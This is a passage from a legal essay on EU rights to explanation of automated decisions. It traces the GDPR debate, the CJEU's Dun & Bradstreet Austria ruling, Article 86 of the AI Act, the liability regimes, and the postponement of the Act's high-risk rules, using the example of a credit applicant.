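The submission to the Commission belongs to the same effort, although the records differ on who wrote it. Schneider names both Comandé and Amram and dates it to September 2020. The catalogue entry dates from May 2021, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and lists only Amram as creator and Comandé as the entry's maintainer. Amram was probably the lead author. The earlier date is more likely for the submission, because its title closely follows that of an outline on which the Commission invited comments until 10 September 2020.

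The submission covered tools to link ethics and law, and what the GDPR could contribute to the EU's AI strategy. The GDPR was a sensible place to start because it already gave people rights against automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about how much those rights were worth, and Comandé had joined that debate in 2017.

### The right to a legible decision

Suppose the bank in the earlier example buys a credit score from an agency and turns the applicant down because her score is low. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions this significant if software alone makes them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. To do that effectively, she needs to know why she was turned down.

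Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the GDPR entitles people to limited information about how an automated system works in general, but not to an explanation of the decision in their own case. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that although no single provision creates the right, it is not "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information".

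In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) instead proposed the term "legibility", which combines transparency with comprehensibility. People often don't know about the algorithms that decide on their mortgage or the price of their insurance, and could not understand them if they did. With machine learning, even the company may not understand its own system. The agency would be transparent if it sent the applicant its source code, but she could not read it, and telling her only that it considers "financial behaviour" would be understandable but give her no useful information.

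Malgieri and Comandé also argued that a company should not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, and that trade secrets should rarely justify refusing a request for information. They wanted companies to test the legibility of their own systems before anyone complains.

### What a scoring agency has to explain

An applicant can easily end up unable to hold either the agency or the bank to account. The agency can argue that it only calculates the score and that the bank makes the decision, while the bank may not know how the agency calculated it. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency has duties of its own towards the applicant.

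In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled much of what those duties include. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

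The information it had already given her made little sense. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. Yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The judges held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. It can't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, for example by telling her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer.

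A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the judgment prevents courts from applying the rule that way.

Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation, which is cautious given the Court's own words. The result is close to what Malgieri and Comandé had wanted, and their article had some indirect influence on it. Richard de la Tour (2024) cites the article in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advocate general's opinion to the Court, on the two senses of "meaningful", comprehensible and significant. The judges took up that passage and treated the senses as complementary. But the opinion also relies on Selbst and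 Powles, and the judgment does not use the word "legibility".

The Court only partly settled how someone can check whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought that, to do this, CK needed the formula, the value assigned to each item of her data, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour thought that she should not get the algorithm, but that the information should be complete enough for her to verify that the method led to the result. The Court's ruling does not include this test. Someone who receives a clear explanation may therefore still have to trust the company that wrote it, unless a court or an authority checks it.

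### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Comandé returned to the subject with a lawyer and a computer scientist in *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025), which sets out what the law and the technology each require of explanations. It shows why a clear explanation can also be wrong. Many tools explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. "Fidelity" is the share of cases in which the two models give the same result. With a fidelity of 0.95, the explanation would predict the wrong outcome for one applicant in 20. Fidelity can also be lower for some groups, such as older people or women, so the people most at risk of an unfair decision may get the least accurate explanations.

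Under the 2025 judgment, the agency's explanation has to be both intelligible and accurate about what the agency "actually applied". A tool that improves one of these qualities may make the other worse. For example, a rule with two conditions is easy for an applicant to understand, but it may poorly approximate a model that uses hundreds of variables.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also distinguish an explanation from a justification. An explanation shows the applicant how the system reached its result, for instance that her postcode lowered her score. A justification would show that the agency was allowed to use her postcode and had collected the data lawfully, and that the result does not discriminate against an ethnic group concentrated in her area. A justification is more useful to anyone who wants to win a case, but the right of access helps much less in getting one than in getting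 an explanation.

Their article also covers consumer law, which bears on Comandé's example of the travel site and the Mac users. Since the EU amended its consumer rules in 2019, a site that compares offers from different traders has had to disclose the main parameters that determine their ranking. If the type of computer is one of them, the site must disclose this, whether or not it can identify the visitor. A general description is enough, so Mac users can learn how the site treats them as a group but get no explanation of a particular search. Still, this is the kind of duty Comandé had hoped to find outside data protection law.

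### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR rules on automated decisions have an obvious weakness. If a bank employee considers the score along with other information and genuinely exercises their own judgment, the decision is not fully automated, and the rights attached to Article 22 may not apply.

In this situation, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank owes this explanation as the "deployer", the Act's name for an organisation that uses an AI system. The agency owes a separate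 explanation under the GDPR.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues think the Act contains the most extensive requirements of this kind so far, but call the right in Article 86 "limited". It applies only where no other EU law already provides it. For consumer loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive largely does. The directive applies from 20 November 2026 and lets a borrower demand a comprehensible explanation and a human review if the lender used automated processing to assess her. Article 86 will matter more to people whom no such law covers, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had consulted a ranking.

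They also see the Act's rules on AI literacy as part of "a quasi-general obligation" to make AI explainable, but this overstates what the rules require. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required companies to make sure that their staff, and others operating AI systems for them, knew enough about AI. Companies had to consider the people on whom they used the systems, but the article did not require them to give those people an explanation.

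Enforcement is also weaker than under the GDPR, which obliges the data protection authority to deal with a complaint. The AI Act allows complaints to a market surveillance authority, which checks products for safety, but the authority uses them mainly to guide its supervision. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 86, so penalties depend on national law.

### Who pays for harm

An applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy by the time she gets an explanation. The title of *Multilayered (Accountable) Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Comandé, 2019) combines liability, the duty to pay for harm, with accountability, the duty to show what one did and why. The applicant needs both, because she would struggle to prove that a model was faulty if the agency had kept no record of which version it used. Comandé had asked for such records in his 2017 chapter.

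EU law now has several layers of liability, but none of them was designed with her in mind:

- **Data protection law.** Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm. The applicant has to prove that the agency broke the GDPR and that this caused her loss. A refusal that is merely mistaken may not qualify.
- **Product liability.** New rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, and courts can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But the rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover a refused loan.
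- **Fault-based liability.** The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could sometimes have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

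A patient injured by diagnostic software is therefore in a much better position than someone wrongly denied credit by a scoring system. The person denied credit has to rely on the GDPR or national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given.

### Which of the seven requirements became binding

The AI Act turned much of the 2019 guidelines into law, but mostly for high-risk systems. These are systems used in products such as medical devices or for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, policing or credit scoring.

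| Requirement in the guidelines | Main duties in the AI Act | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to supervise the system and override it | High-risk |
| Technical robustness and safety | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | High-risk |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training and test data | High-risk |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers; notice that a user is dealing with a chatbot; explanations under Article 86 | High-risk for the instructions and most explanations; chatbots in general for the notice |
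| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data; accessibility for people with disabilities | High-risk |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none, apart from documenting energy use | General-purpose models |
| Accountability | Risk management, technical documentation, logs and an assessment before sale | High-risk |

The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation, in any AI system, and the GDPR applies whenever a system processes personal data. For everything else, the guidelines remain voluntary. Recital 27 of the Act describes the seven requirements as non-binding and encourages companies to use them as a basis for codes of conduct and good practice. An app that recommends films, for example, does not have to meet most of them.

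Parliaments can also write ethical principles into a statute without making them much more enforceable. Italy did something like this in its 2025 AI law. In a commentary on that law, Anrò (2026) calls the provision on general principles programmatic, meaning that it sets a direction, and considers its contents true ethical principles. An applicant who wants an explanation from a bank still needs a more specific rule.

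Even the binding duties have been delayed. Ferri and Villani (2026) explain in *Il Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale (AI Act)* that most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. OGID (2026), a legal observatory at Rome's Sapienza University, reports that the EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the original date.

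Stringhi (2026) reports in *(segue) il pacchetto "Digital Ominibus"* that the Commission argued its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. The end result would be the same, but in the meantime a bank that uses a biased scoring system does not have to meet the Act's standards for data or human oversight. The delay may even affect the right to an explanation under Article 86. The Commission's proposal also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right does not yet apply to any system. In December 2026, the applicant's best claims are still those under the GDPR and consumer credit law.

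### Designing for ethics or for legal protection

Comandé's 2017 recommendation to build ethical principles into algorithms resembles what people now call ethics by design, which Commission guidance from 2021 breaks down into 63 tasks over a system's life. In *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Moraes (2026) compares ethics by design with "legal protection by design", an idea of the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt.

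Moraes finds five weaknesses in ethics by design. Ethical values do not always correspond to fundamental rights, and ethical theories disagree with one another. Nobody can enforce the values, nobody has the authority to settle disputes about them, and there is no agreed procedure for when they conflict. For example, a team may be able to check a credit model for racial bias only by collecting data on race, which customers would rather keep private. Under ethics by design, the team is expected to care about both fairness and privacy but has to decide for itself which comes first.

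Legal protection by design means building a system so that the law can be applied to its decisions later. The scoring agency would log the data and model version behind each score, allow a person to review the result and let the applicant contest it. These measures would give a court or an authority the evidence to decide whether the score was lawful. Hildebrandt distinguishes this approach from software that tries to apply the law automatically, which would leave people with no one to hear their objections.

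The first of the five weaknesses is less convincing than the others. Moraes writes that technical robustness lacks a clear counterpart among fundamental rights, yet the AI Act contains detailed duties on it. The EU's Charter has an article on environmental protection, but the environmental part of the guidelines stayed almost entirely voluntary. Whether a value became law seems to have depended more on what legislators were willing to impose than on its connection to a right.

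### Compliance on paper

Companies can treat legal duties as superficially as ethical ones, filling in the forms, publishing the notices and carrying on as before. Cookie banners, for example, exist because of the law but can leave users hardly better protected. Moraes cites them as legal protection by design, but concedes that many rely on deceptive layouts to make people accept more tracking than they need or realise.

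The AI Act leaves room for the same thing. The provider of a credit scoring system checks for itself whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must keep technical documents that authorities can request, which a company filling in the 2019 ethics checklist did not have to do. But the documents won't deter violations if authorities lack the staff or powers to read them. OGID notes that an Italian draft decree on the authorities' powers under the Act dates only from June 2026.

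Moraes also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud and wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of families. He uses it to show how little ethical commitments can help people in such a system. The scandal shows the limits of law equally well, because the Netherlands already had data protection and equality legislation, and officials broke it for years.

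CK's case is an even clearer warning that someone can have a right confirmed in court and still receive no explanation. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed her right to information, and the decision became final. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused on the ground that the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision.

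She challenged the city's refusal before another court, an option that a customer relying on an ethics code would not have. That court appointed an expert and put its questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first court had ruled in her favour, and the case then went back to Vienna for the judges there to decide what the company must tell her.
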